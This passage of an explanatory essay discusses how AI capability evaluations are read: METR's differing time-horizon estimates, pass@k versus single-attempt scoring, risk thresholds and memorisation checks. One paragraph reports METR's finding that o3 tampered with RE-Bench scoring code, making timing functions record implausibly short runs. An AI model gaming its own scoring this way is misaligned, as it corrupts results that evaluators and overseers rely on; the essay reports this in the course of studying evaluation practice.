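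Readers can make a similar mistake with METR's reports, which give different estimates for one unchanged model. In February 2025, METR estimated DeepSeek-V3's time horizon at slightly over 30 minutes. In June, with more tasks and eight attempts at each, it estimated 18 minutes, with an interval from about nine to 35. The June estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a newer model, was 27 minutes. Someone who compared February's figure for V3 with June's for R1 would conclude that DeepSeek's models had got worse, but in June the newer model had the higher estimate.

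### What it does to a risk threshold

A safety report often has to show that a model lacks some ability. An overestimate is safer for this purpose, because a model that still falls short probably lacks the ability. In METR's RE-Bench test, DeepSeek-V3 only matched an expert at the 24th percentile, even with the benefit of 16 attempts. Counting single attempts would have strengthened METR's conclusion that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research much.

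OpenAI's PaperBench results have the opposite bias. The company defines High capability in self-improvement as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer", and used single-attempt PaperBench results as part of the evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex falls short. A laboratory that ran many attempts might get more from the model. OpenAI partly acknowledges this in the o3 card, where it describes its results as probable lower bounds because better scaffolds could raise them. Because the threshold has no fixed score, no one can say how many points a larger k would have to add to change the decision.

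A larger k is realistic only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. OpenAI gives this reason for using pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, since a real engineer would not have the hidden tests. By the same reasoning, pass@10 on MLE-bench is generous. In the GPT-5.2-Codex card, OpenAI uses pass@12 for hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a secret text, because an attacker would know when they had found it. On another hacking benchmark, OpenAI uses pass@1 because it wants to measure consistency and repeated failures could alert a defender.

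The larger k is, the more likely a best-of-k set is to include a tampered attempt. The o3 system card reports METR's finding that o3 interfered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 attempts at RE-Bench's kernel task, for example by making the timing functions record an implausibly short run. If no one had checked, about 64% of best-of-4 sets drawn from those attempts would have contained a tampered result. METR scored successful tampering as zero in its time horizon estimates, which keeps false results out of the average but can understate the ability of a model that could also have solved the task honestly.

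METR notes in its DeepSeek-V3 report that its tasks are easier than real autonomous research or crime, so failing them is good evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities, but matching people on them does not show that it has those abilities. This caveat applies to thresholds more generally. Chan and colleagues similarly note that MLE-bench competitions have clear goals, clean data and a fixed measure of success, while in real AI research, finding the right data and measure is often part of the problem.

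The MLE-bench paper's check for memorised solutions also has limits that retellings leave out. The 2024 check found no systematic effect for GPT-4o, and the paper makes no guarantees about later models. The agents with the highest scores in the directories use much newer models, which the check did not cover. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset after seeing the first few.
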